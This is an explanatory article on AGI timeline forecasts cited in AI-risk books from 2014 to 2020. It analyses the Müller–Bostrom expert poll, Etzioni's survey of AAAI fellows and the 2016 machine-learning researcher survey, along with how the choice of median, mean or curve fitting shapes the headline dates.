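# AGI timeline estimates in the AI risk books and interview collections of 2014–2020

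## The books and what a timeline estimate says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that humans can do, though writers set the threshold in different places. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when someone will build one. Between 2014 and 2020, two Oxford philosophers, an economist, a physicist and several computer scientists wrote popular books about how such machines might affect the world. Most of the books include some kind of date, but it often comes from someone else, usually the respondents to a poll. One author put a poll result on the book's cover, while another declined to make predictions.

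Many of the books discuss not only AGI but also superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition does not require a machine. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, recalls that Bostrom raised eyebrows by discussing the selection and modification of human embryos as a possible path. In arguments about timelines, however, the word nearly always refers to computers.

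### The books

| Author or editor, title | Year | Subject | Date given or cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | How superintelligence might arise, and why it would be hard to control | An expert poll |
| Murray Shanahan, *The Technological Singularity* | 2015 | Scenarios for human-level AI and its aftermath | None of his own |
| John Brockman (ed.), *What to Think About Machines That Think* | 2015 | Short essays on one question | Left to each essayist |
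| Robin Hanson, *The Age of Em* | 2016 | A society run by emulated brains | A loose horizon, for emulations only |
| Max Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | 2017 | Possible futures with AI at and beyond human level | A conference poll |
| Toby Walsh, *2062* | 2018 | Work, politics and daily life once machines match people | A poll's median, in the title |
| Martin Ford, *Architects of Intelligence* | 2018 | Interviews with 23 people in AI | One guess per willing interviewee |
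| John Brockman (ed.), *Possible Minds* | 2019 | 25 essays on AI | Left to each essayist |
| Stuart Russell, *Human Compatible* | 2019 | How to keep advanced AI beneficial | A loose remark, no year |
| Toby Ord, *The Precipice* | 2020 | Threats to humanity's long-term future, AI among them | An expert survey of 2016 |

The last column doesn't show some differences. Shanahan's publisher says explicitly that he wanted to explore scenarios rather than make predictions, although the summary in Penguin Random House's *What it would mean if ordinary human intelligence were enhanced* mentions other theorists who expect a "singularity" around the middle of the century. Shanahan uses the term for the moment when human-level AI starts to improve itself and soon surpasses people. The best-known dates for the singularity come from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In an interview reported in China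 Daily's *Chinese edition of Technological Singularity comes at right time* (2016), Shanahan distinguished his own book from Kurzweil's by saying that Kurzweil "was very precise (about time)".

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is about brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer model with the same connections as one particular scanned human brain, and it can be copied and put to work like an employee. Hanson thinks cheap ems may come before anyone writes human-level AI from scratch, so his timeline does not apply to the other authors' question. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, reviewed experts' forecasts and sketched 12 futures. He also invited the public to answer his book's questions online. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) gives the replies of the first 14,866 people, who were self-selected.

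The collections partly grew out of the single-author books. In *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, Brockman (2015) put the title question to the contributors to his website Edge, and 186 of them replied. His prompt, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reproduced in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, named Bostrom and superintelligence near the top. It did not ask for a year for AGI. The essays came out as a book that October, Brockman's *What to Think About Machines That Think* (2015). Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, asked everyone he interviewed for a year, so his is the only one of the three collections with comparable dates. Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence* counts 45 individuals across *Architects of Intelligence* and *Possible Minds*, counting Russell, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the computer scientist Judea Pearl once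 each because they appear in both.

### What AI could do in 2014 and in 2020

When Bostrom published his book, each successful AI system still did only one job. In his chapter on AI, which *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reprints, Ord describes a pattern that researchers had understood since the 1980s: calculus and chess, which people find hard, are much easier to program than recognising a cat or picking up an egg. Computers had passed the best human chess players in 1997, with the help of extensive hand-built chess knowledge. IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, then disappointed in medicine. Neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples, had begun to do well with images. But the best Go players still beat the best Go programs, and the result that Ord treats as a proof of concept for general agents came only in 2015, when a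 single algorithm learned to play dozens of Atari video games from only the score and the pixels on the screen.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked machine learning researchers when AI would outperform people at translating languages, writing high-school essays, driving trucks, working in retail, writing a bestseller and performing surgery. In 2016, AI could not yet outperform people at any of these tasks.

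By early 2020, Ord could point to much more progress in AI. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), the excerpt that ran in Nautilus, he cited machine translation close to the level of a human translator, photorealistic pictures of people who did not exist, and imitations of a voice after a few minutes of listening. His main example was AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind built in 2017. It taught itself chess from scratch and within hours played better than any human or traditional program. The same algorithm did likewise at Go, and this generality impressed Ord. Still, a board game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and most mental work has neither. That February, Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, told the Carnegie Council (2020) that nobody knew how to make a machine decide sensibly over long timescales, or accumulate concepts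 and build new ones on top of them. ChatGPT was released more than two and a half years later, so none of these authors had seen the public use a chatbot for essays, computer code and homework.

### How forecasters state a timeline

The simplest timeline is a single year. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* has examples going back to 1950, including one from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. A single year is easy to remember and check, but it leaves out how sure the forecaster is. Two people could both say 2045 even if one were nearly certain that AGI would arrive between 2040 and 2050, and the other thought it could come next year or next century and gave 2045 as a rough midpoint. They would seem to agree but would plan very differently.

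A 50% date is clearer. It is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and in one person's forecast it is called the median date. Ford used this form. It still gives only the midpoint, and readers easily mistake it for the year when the forecaster expects AGI to arrive. The uncertainty around it can be wide. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that his 50% date for a threshold well on the way to superintelligence was twelve years away, but that he could not rule out nine months.

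To show the spread, a forecaster can add a 10% date and a 90% date. An early case comes from a 2009 conference on AGI, where Baum and colleagues questioned 21 attendees. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the group's median answers for a machine that passes the Turing test (holding a typed conversation well enough for a judge to take it for a person) were:

| Probability that it has happened | Year |
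|---|---|
| 10% | 2020 |
| 50% | 2040 |
| 90% | 2075 |

The three points form a rising curve when probability is plotted against year. The attendees put a 40% chance on AGI arriving between 2020 and 2040, another 40% on it arriving between 2040 and 2075, and 10% on it arriving after 2075 or never. The curve rises more slowly at the late end, which is typical of AGI timelines because AGI cannot arrive before today but there is no limit to how late it can arrive. Each figure is the median answer to a separate question, so quite possibly none of the 21 attendees held this exact set of views.

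*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts combine the answers to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's three pairs, then combine all the curves into one. Many curves could fit three points, so the analysts have to judge what happens between and beyond them. Combining the curves also involves judgement. A headline year from such a survey therefore depends on the analysts' choices as well as the researchers' opinions.

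A forecaster can also fix the years and estimate a probability for each. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in 2021 that he saw a more than 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The probability in a forecast like this does not reach 90% before 2100, and it need never reach 90%, because a forecaster can believe there is a real chance that transformative AI will never be developed.

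Ord read the 2016 survey as showing more about what experts find plausible than about when AGI will be created, and he noted how much the respondents disagreed. Six years later, he argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that lasting disagreement among well-informed people is a reason for each person to spread their probability over a broad range of years. A narrow range implies that the experts who disagree with it are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. This argument seems right as far as it goes, though a broad forecast is also safe to make because almost no outcome could discredit it.

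### Why the mean falls later than the median

When a group gives dates, somebody has to boil them down, and the choice of method can move the result by decades. Take five invented answers to the question of when AGI is 50% likely: 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2250. The median is the middle one, 2040. The mean is their sum divided by five:

(2030 + 2035 + 2040 + 2050 + 2250) / 5 = 2081

The mean is 41 years later than the median and later than four of the five people's answers. This is entirely due to the one sceptic, who answered 2250. If she changed her answer to 2500, the mean would rise to 2131 and the median would stay at 2040. An optimist can't lower the mean by as much, because the earliest possible answer is the present year.

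Real surveys show the same tilt, usually in a milder form. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2017) asked when conversation between people and machines would be routine in customer service and retail. The median answer was 2023 and the mean was 2025. The reported 95% interval around the mean ran from 2014 to 2035, so it began three years before the results came out. The interval is roughly symmetric around the mean, so it is a poor fit for answers that cluster in the early years with a long tail of later ones.

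The median also has the practical advantage that it can include people who answer "never". Walsh surveyed about 300 AI experts for his book, and he told the Australian government's behavioural economics team, in BETA's *How will artificial intelligence shape our future?* (2020), that 8% of them gave that answer. When the answers are put in order, "never" goes after the latest year, and the middle answer can still be found. A mean can't include "never", so an analyst who wants one must either drop those respondents, which makes the group look more optimistic than it was, or invent a year for them. Walsh said that his colleagues made their prediction "on average" and a few sentences later called the figure a median. People often blur the two terms in everyday speech, so it is worth checking which one a quoted date refers to.

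### Calibration and accuracy

A forecaster is well calibrated when her stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the events she calls 70% likely occur. Accuracy is how close forecasts come to the actual outcomes. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A second forecaster who declares each day wet or dry with complete certainty, and is right 95% of the time, is far more accurate but slightly overconfident, because 5% of his forecasts are wrong.

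Track records of technology forecasts usually measure accuracy. Hanson's book, in a passage that the blog Slate Star Codex quotes in *Book Review* (2016), praises *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, because 80% of its forecasts about computers and communications were correct. That record would show good calibration only if Kahn and Wiener had been about 80% confident in each forecast. If they had been 99% sure, it would show overconfidence.

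AGI's arrival is a single event, so it cannot show whether anyone's timeline was well calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. If AGI arrives in 2029, she can fairly say that things with a 10% chance sometimes happen. She can say the same if it arrives in 2100, because she left a 10% chance that it would not arrive by 2090. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% could be plainly refuted. If a rival had given 60% by 2030, arrival in 2029 would favour his forecast over hers by six to one, but he might have been lucky. Polling a hundred experts does not help, because they are all forecasting the same event. Testing calibration requires many forecasts from the same person about events that can turn out differently from one another.

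## The expert poll behind Superintelligence

When the first computers appeared in the 1940s, people often expected machines with human-like general intelligence in about twenty years. At the start of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns that the expected date has since receded by a year every year. He thinks twenty years suits forecasters because it is soon enough to interest people but leaves time for breakthroughs nobody can yet picture, and because the forecaster's career may be over before anyone can check the prediction. Later in the same chapter, he turns to what AI researchers expected, drawing on a poll that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller conducted in 2012 and 2013.

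Müller and Bostrom (2016) published the full results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They invited about 550 people from four groups and received 170 replies. The median respondent thought "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the authors' term for roughly human-level AI, was 50% likely to exist by 2040. The 2040 date depends a good deal on who answered and how the authors combined the answers.

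### Earlier polls of conference audiences

Müller and Bostrom worded their questions so that they could compare the answers with those of earlier, smaller polls. In one of these, a 2009 poll by Baum and colleagues, the 21 respondents gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass the school exams of a nine-year-old by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040, and do Nobel-quality research by 2045. According to AI Impacts, the respondents agreed on little about the order of the milestones, except that superhuman AI would not come before the others. Asking them to imagine an extra $100 billion of funding moved their dates by only a few years (a typo on some forms made it $1 billion). When some asked which version of the Turing test was meant, the organisers steered them towards a one-hour conversation because a chatbot might get through five minutes by trickery.

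Seventeen of the 21 respondents said they were actively doing AI research. But they had come to a conference for people trying to build AGI directly, and AI Impacts considers such people highly selected for optimism about when AGI will arrive.

In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom put a similar question to the audience of the Winter Intelligence Conference. They asked when human-level machine intelligence would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. Thirty-five people replied, 41% of those asked. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of notes for an online discussion of Bostrom's book, lists their median dates as 2028, 2050 and 2150. Many of the audience had also attended the 2009 conference, yet the 2011 group's 50% date was ten years later than the 2009 group's, and its 90% date was 75 years later.

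A less sympathetic audience had given much longer timelines. In 2006, the organisers of a Dartmouth College conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of AI research asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". The vote isn't directly comparable with the later polls, because "every other aspect" is a demanding standard and the audience included theoreticians as well as AI researchers, but it shows how much the result can depend on who is asked.

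### The four groups

| Group | Invitees | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% |
| AGI | Participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI in December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% |
| TOP100 | The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% |
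| All | | 170 of 549 | 31% |

The groups differed in background and outlook. Müller and Bostrom describe the PT-AI participants as mostly theorists, many of them sceptical of claims that AI would progress easily. The AGI participants mostly did technical work and believed that the field should return to its original goal of general intelligence. The Greek association admits only published AI researchers. The TOP100 were older than the average academic, and many worked in the United States.

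People in the first two groups probably replied so much more often because they knew who was writing to them. Müller had organised the 2011 conference, and the two authors had organised or hosted the Oxford ones. Some people belonged to more than one group. The authors sent them one questionnaire and counted the reply once for each group, so slightly fewer than 170 people replied.

Computer scientists sent 107 of the replies, philosophers 20, and psychologists or cognitive scientists 14. On a scale from 0 to 9, respondents rated their expertise in technical AI work at 6.26 on average and their expertise on the poll's questions at 5.85.

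Two-thirds of the invitees didn't respond, which raises the worry that people who thought the subject foolish didn't bother to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. The authors picked 28 non-respondents at random from the PT-AI and TOP100 groups and pressed them by personal email, and three responded. The two from the TOP100 expected HLMI much sooner than the other TOP100 respondents did. The differences reported in the paper imply that their average 50% date was about 2025. The authors found no support for the idea that non-respondents expected later dates, though they admitted that the sample was too small for a confident judgement. It's also doubtful that people who answer only after repeated emails share Dreyfus's objections.

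### What the questionnaire asked

Müller and Bostrom avoided the terms "artificial general intelligence", "singularity" and "human-level" because they thought some respondents would object to them or associate them with a particular camp. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. In hindsight, Müller and Bostrom thought they should have explained "most professions", which could mean most of the occupations on a list or the occupations that most working people have. These differ greatly because a few common jobs employ a great many people. Later surveys kept the name HLMI but changed its definition.

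Before asking for dates, the questionnaire asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, to get people thinking about what the task involved. Cognitive science came first, with 47.9%. Artificial neural networks, on which nearly all later progress has relied, came fourth with 39.6%, and large datasets received 35.5%. Whole brain emulation received 46% in the AGI group and 0% in the TOP100. The survey found no relevant link between the approaches people favoured and the dates they gave. Oddly, 17.8% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet nearly all respondents gave a year by which HLMI would be at least 50% likely.

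For the question about dates, respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They then chose the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist. For each, they could pick any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never".

The assumption that science continues undisturbed makes the dates earlier than they would be in a full forecast. Respondents were supposed to leave out risks such as nuclear war or a collapse of research funding. Suppose a respondent thought HLMI was 50% likely by 2050 under this assumption, but saw a 10% chance that a disaster would stop research before HLMI could arrive. Her overall probability for 2050 would be 0.9 × 50%, or 45%, and her overall 50% date would be somewhat later than the one she entered.

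### The dates

| Group | Median 10% date | Median 50% date | Median 90% date | Mean 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |
| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 |

The paper and the results that the poll's organisers posted on the PT-AI conference website both give 2024, 2050 and 2070 for the TOP100. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives 2022, 2040 and 2075 for that group and credits them to Bostrom's book, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists the same three years. These match the poll's combined results, so somebody probably copied the wrong row. AI Impacts also gives the PT-AI response rate as 43%, but 43 is the number of replies.

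Müller and Bostrom wrote that the experts expected AI to reach overall human ability probably by 2040–50 and very likely by 2075. They also noted that AI predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. The combined 50% date in their poll was 27 or 28 years ahead. The TOP100 group's was 37 years ahead, which fits the pattern less well.

Three features of the calculation affect these dates.

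The mean of the 50% dates was 2081, 41 years after the median, because a few very late answers pulled it up. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 153 years, so some respondents must have expected HLMI to take centuries. Quoting only the 2040 median leaves out these forecasts.

Attendees of the two AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies (42%) and had the earliest median 50% date, 2040. The other groups' medians were 2048, 2050 and 2050. A pooled median can't fall outside the range of the group medians, so without the AGI attendees the combined 50% date would be between 2048 and 2050. The headline year of 2040 is therefore eight to ten years earlier because the poll included two conferences of AGI enthusiasts who were keen to reply. The combined median exactly matches the AGI attendees' median, presumably because many people chose the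 round year 2040.

The TOP100, the most-cited researchers, had a later median 50% date than the AGI group. But their mean was 2072, a year earlier than the AGI group's, because fewer of them gave extremely late answers. The poll therefore doesn't show that eminent scientists were consistently more cautious than excited outsiders.

Two people ticked "never" for the 10% date, seven (4.1%) for the 50% date and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% date. The medians and means exclude these answers. Someone who ticked "never" for the 90% date could still think HLMI 80% likely in the long run.

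Leaving out the "never" answers makes little difference at the 50% level, where adding those seven people would move the median by only three or four places. It matters more at the 90% level. If everyone else gave a year, 2075 is the median of 142 answers. Adding the 28 "never" answers brings the total to 170 and moves the median 14 places later, so that about 60% of the named years fall at or before it. The new median is probably some way past 2075, so the claim that experts gave HLMI a nine in ten chance by 2075 is too strong for the sample as a whole.

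Muehlhauser's (2015) review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, avoided much of the problem by using only the TOP100. He found that in every other survey, the participants mostly weren't AI scientists, were mainly HLMI researchers and enthusiasts, or had not been chosen by any objective criterion. He wanted someone to repeat the TOP100 poll every three to five years with more people and a better response rate. He concluded that "very little" was known about HLMI timelines, and his own 70% interval ran from about 10 to 120 years.

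His choice seems sensible, but it leaves 29 respondents. The World Economic Forum (2014) was citing this group when it told general readers, in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, that AI scientists "strongly expect" HLMI this century but find it very hard to say when. That fairly describes the group's median answers, but it is much less certain that it describes the 71 people who did not reply, let alone the rest of the field.

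### From human level to superintelligence

Bostrom's book was mainly about what might follow human-level AI, and the poll included a question on this. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point, then estimated the probability that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty years.

| Group | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
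|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 10% | 75% |

The AGI group distorts this result more than it distorts the dates. The combined figure for thirty years is 75%, but no other group had a median above 60%, so leaving out the AGI participants would bring the combined median down to between 50% and 60%. According to the paper's abstract, experts expect the step to superintelligence to take less than thirty years. That fits the AGI group well, but the TOP100 group gave it only a 50% chance.

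No group thought a jump within two years was likely, but a 5% or 10% chance of such a sudden change is not negligible. The mean for two years was 19%, nearly double the median, so a minority must have thought it much more likely.

Estimating when superintelligence will arrive requires multiplying the probabilities, not just adding thirty years to 2040 to get 2070. For the TOP100, a 90% chance of HLMI by 2070 and a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI give a 45% chance of superintelligence by 2100 (0.9 × 50%). This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions and ignores HLMI arriving after 2070.

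The last question was whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity in the long run. On average, respondents gave a 52% probability to a good or extremely good outcome and 31% to a bad or extremely bad one, including 18% for "existential catastrophe". TOP100 respondents gave 21% to a bad or extremely bad outcome, including 8% for existential catastrophe.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

*Superintelligence* attracted a good deal of press coverage, some of which made the danger sound close. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected and decided to survey researchers. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent his anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows, honoured for significant contributions to the field, usually over at least a decade. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports 80 replies, a response rate of 41%.

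Respondents answered one question, which quoted Bostrom's description of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when they thought we would achieve it.

| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

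Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September. He in effect added the last two rows together to get the 92.5% of fellows who thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. He regarded anything more than 25 years off as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few of the people who really know the field considered AI a threat to humanity. He also complained that Bostrom's main source on when human-level AI would arrive was opinion polls.

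Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, who had taken part in Etzioni's survey, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive and had inferred from the answers whether experts considered it a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked how it would affect humanity, and more than half of the TOP100 respondents had put at least a 15% chance on a bad or extremely bad effect.

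Russell had ticked "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Bostrom would have been in a similar position, since he thought the medians in his own poll gave too little weight to late dates. He wrote in his book that its argument does not require a breakthrough to be near. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's inference to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away. They also noted that his headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. The 75% figure is right, but "inevitable" goes slightly too far, since someone can expect superintelligence without thinking it inevitable.

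Etzioni answered on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and stood by his view that claims about AI risk should rest on data. He wrote that time would tell on their remaining disagreements.

### Whether the two polls conflict

Dafoe and Russell argued that Etzioni's results were what one would expect from the earlier poll, because more than half of that poll's respondents had given dates over 25 years away for only a 50% chance of human-level AI. This is clearly true of the TOP100, whose median was 2050. For the whole sample, it depends on the starting date, because the median of 2040 was more than 25 years away in 2013 but slightly less than that when Etzioni sent out his survey.

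The case for agreement is stronger once superintelligence is included. Etzioni's 25-year window ended in 2041. For the TOP100, a straight line between the 10% date of 2024 and the 50% date of 2050 gives about a 36% chance of HLMI by 2041. The same group thought superintelligence was 50% likely within thirty years of HLMI. Fewer than thirty years would have passed since HLMI by 2041, so the chance of superintelligence by then was at most about 18%, half of 36%. Anyone with these typical views would have ticked "in more than 25 years" or "never".

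Even the AGI group would have done so, because its medians imply about a 52% chance of HLMI by 2041 and a 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years after HLMI, which puts the chance of superintelligence by 2041 at 47% at most. These calculations treat the medians as one person's opinions, so they can't show how many individuals would have ticked each box. But the two surveys show no sign of conflict on the timing of superintelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute said that a more detailed comparison by Dafoe and Russell had also found the surveys similar, though the institute was not a neutral judge, since Bostrom was its director.

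The "never" answers are harder to reconcile. A quarter of the AAAI fellows said that superintelligence would never come, while only 4.1% of the earlier respondents said that HLMI would never become 50% likely. Some of the gap must come from the different events, because a person can expect machines to do most jobs as well as a typical worker and still doubt that they will ever far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. Müller and Bostrom's question about superintelligence had no "never" option and went no further than thirty years. The TOP100 left a 50% chance that superintelligence would take longer or never arrive. The rest of the gap could come from the samples. Etzioni's fellows had not signed up for a conference on AGI, and his survey took one click, so it may have drawn answers from sceptics who would have ignored a longer questionnaire with Bostrom's name on it.

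Etzioni's poll was a reasonable corrective to articles that made superintelligence sound imminent, since only six of the 80 fellows expected it by 2041. But it could not support his conclusion about the threat. The answer "more than 25 years" covered both someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 and someone who expected it in 3000, and they might disagree about whether to start preparing.

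## The larger surveys and conference polls cited in later books

Two months after Etzioni polled the AAAI fellows, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and four colleagues sent a longer questionnaire to people publishing in machine learning. Toby Ord relied on their results in *The Precipice*. Toby Walsh ran his own survey early in 2017 and took the title of his book *2062* from it. Max Tegmark quoted informal polls from two conferences in *Life 3.0*.

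### The 2016 survey

Grace and her colleagues contacted everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of two leading conferences, NIPS and ICML. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 352 of the 1,634 authors replied, or 21%. Nobody had to attend an AGI conference to be invited, so the sample avoided the main weakness of the 2012–13 poll. The invitation didn't mention the subject, the survey took about 12 minutes, and the team offered to pay participants. The team compared respondents with a random sample of people who hadn't replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. That is reassuring, although the two groups could still have held different views about AGI.

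The team kept the name "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) but raised the standard. HLMI would exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the rest of the wording. Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. Taken literally, the definition excludes a machine that matches people at everything but costs twice as much to run.

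The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years of 2016 (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

Respondents disagreed widely. The combined forecast of those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The gap between China and the United States was wider still, at 28 years against 76. Neither citation count nor seniority predicted people's answers. The regional groups were small (68 people from Asia and 64 from North America), but a 44-year gap is hard to dismiss, and it means that the headline year depends partly on where the researchers publishing at two conferences had studied. Slate Star Codex pointed out that some individuals were practically certain of HLMI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. Respondents seem not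 to have realised how much they disagreed, since more than half of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive.

### How individual answers became one curve

Half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until HLMI would be that likely. The other half received three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and gave the probability that HLMI would exist by the end of each. Someone with a settled view should give matching answers either way, but the median respondent in the first half put a 50% chance on HLMI within 40 years, compared with only 30% in the second half.

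Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, reported that asking for probabilities rather than years consistently produced later forecasts for HLMI and for most tasks and occupations. Forecasting researchers had seen this effect before but had no clear evidence about which format gives more accurate predictions. The team therefore averaged the forecasts of the groups asked in each format to get the headline estimate of 45 years.

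To turn each person's three answers into a curve, the analysts used the gamma distribution, which starts at 0% in the present and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers define it: one sets its shape and the other stretches or squeezes it along the time axis. For each respondent, the analysts chose the pair that made the squared distances between the curve and the three answers as small as possible. They then took each future year in turn and averaged everyone's probabilities for it. If Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that HLMI will exist t years from now, and there are n people, the group's probability is

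F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The combined 50% date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Averaging probabilities gives extreme sceptics less influence than averaging dates would. Someone who expects HLMI in 2250 and someone who expects it in 2500 both add almost nothing to the figure for 2060, so replacing one with the other barely changes it. People with very short timelines have much more influence over the early part of the curve. If one of ten researchers is certain that HLMI will arrive within nine years and the other nine think this impossible, their average is a 10% chance, which none of them believes.

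In the real survey, the median respondent who was asked for dates put a 10% chance of HLMI 15 years away, and the median respondent who was asked for probabilities gave it a 1% chance within 10 years. Neither is close to the headline figure of 10% within 9 years, which comes from a minority with short timelines. Slate Star Codex wrote that half of the experts saw at least a 10% chance of above-human AI within ten years, but these medians show that fewer than half did.

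The choice of averaging method made less difference to the 50% date. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reanalysed the 2016 answers by taking the median of each of the two numbers that define the gamma curves, and got 2058 instead of 2061. They also noted that neither method can represent someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive, because a gamma curve always approaches 100%.

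### All tasks or all occupations

Another randomly chosen group of respondents estimated when "full automation of labour" would be possible, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave this a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years, or by 2138, which is 77 years later than the corresponding date for HLMI.

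The order is the wrong way round. Every occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. Full automation should become possible no later than HLMI, and perhaps earlier, since some tasks don't belong to anyone's job. The plain medians, before any curve fitting, show the same contradiction:

| Event | Years until 10%, 50% and 90% likely | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
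|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10%, 30% (40 years, not 50) |
| AI researcher's job automated | 25, 50, 100 | 0%, 1%, 10% |
| Full automation of labour | 50, 90, 200 | 0%, 0.01%, 3% |

The last figure in the high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) row is for 40 years because of a typo in the questionnaire. At 20 years, the median chance of HLMI was a thousand times the median chance of full automation. Respondents also expected machines to be able to do every task ten years before machines could do the respondents' own jobs.

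Part of the 77-year gap comes from the curve fitting. Half of the people who were asked for probabilities gave full automation a chance of 3% or less within 50 years, and they did not say when it would reach 50%. Their 50% dates came from the fitted gamma curve and were far beyond any date they had been asked about. Among people who named the 50% date themselves, the median was 90 years, or 2106. This is still 50 years later than the comparable date for HLMI, so the curve fitting can't be the whole explanation. The question about jobs was assigned at random, so it is also unlikely that the pessimists all happened to get it.

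The order of the questions probably mattered more. Before the question about full automation, respondents had given forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They had then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and estimated when machines would be able to do it. The median 50% date for that occupation was 100 years away, and they then put full automation 90 years away. Respondents seem to have carried over the date they had just given, which is sensible, since all jobs can be automated only when the last one can. The people asked about HLMI were not reminded of the hardest case, so the later date given for full automation may be the better-considered one.

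Walsh's survey of AI experts the following year gives some evidence that thinking about particular jobs doesn't always push the date into the next century. The experts sorted 70 occupations by their risk of automation before they reached his question about HLMI, and their median date was still 2061. But they only had to decide whether each job was at risk within two decades, and his standard for HLMI was lower.

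Slate Star Codex suggested that researchers gave a late date for the automation of their own job because they know in detail how hard AI research is, but picture writing a bestseller only vaguely, as a matter of being good with words. The same contrast could apply to "every task", which is abstract, and "every occupation", which brings real people to mind. The word "labour" may also have led respondents to think about unions, regulators and reluctant customers, even though they were instructed to ignore adoption.

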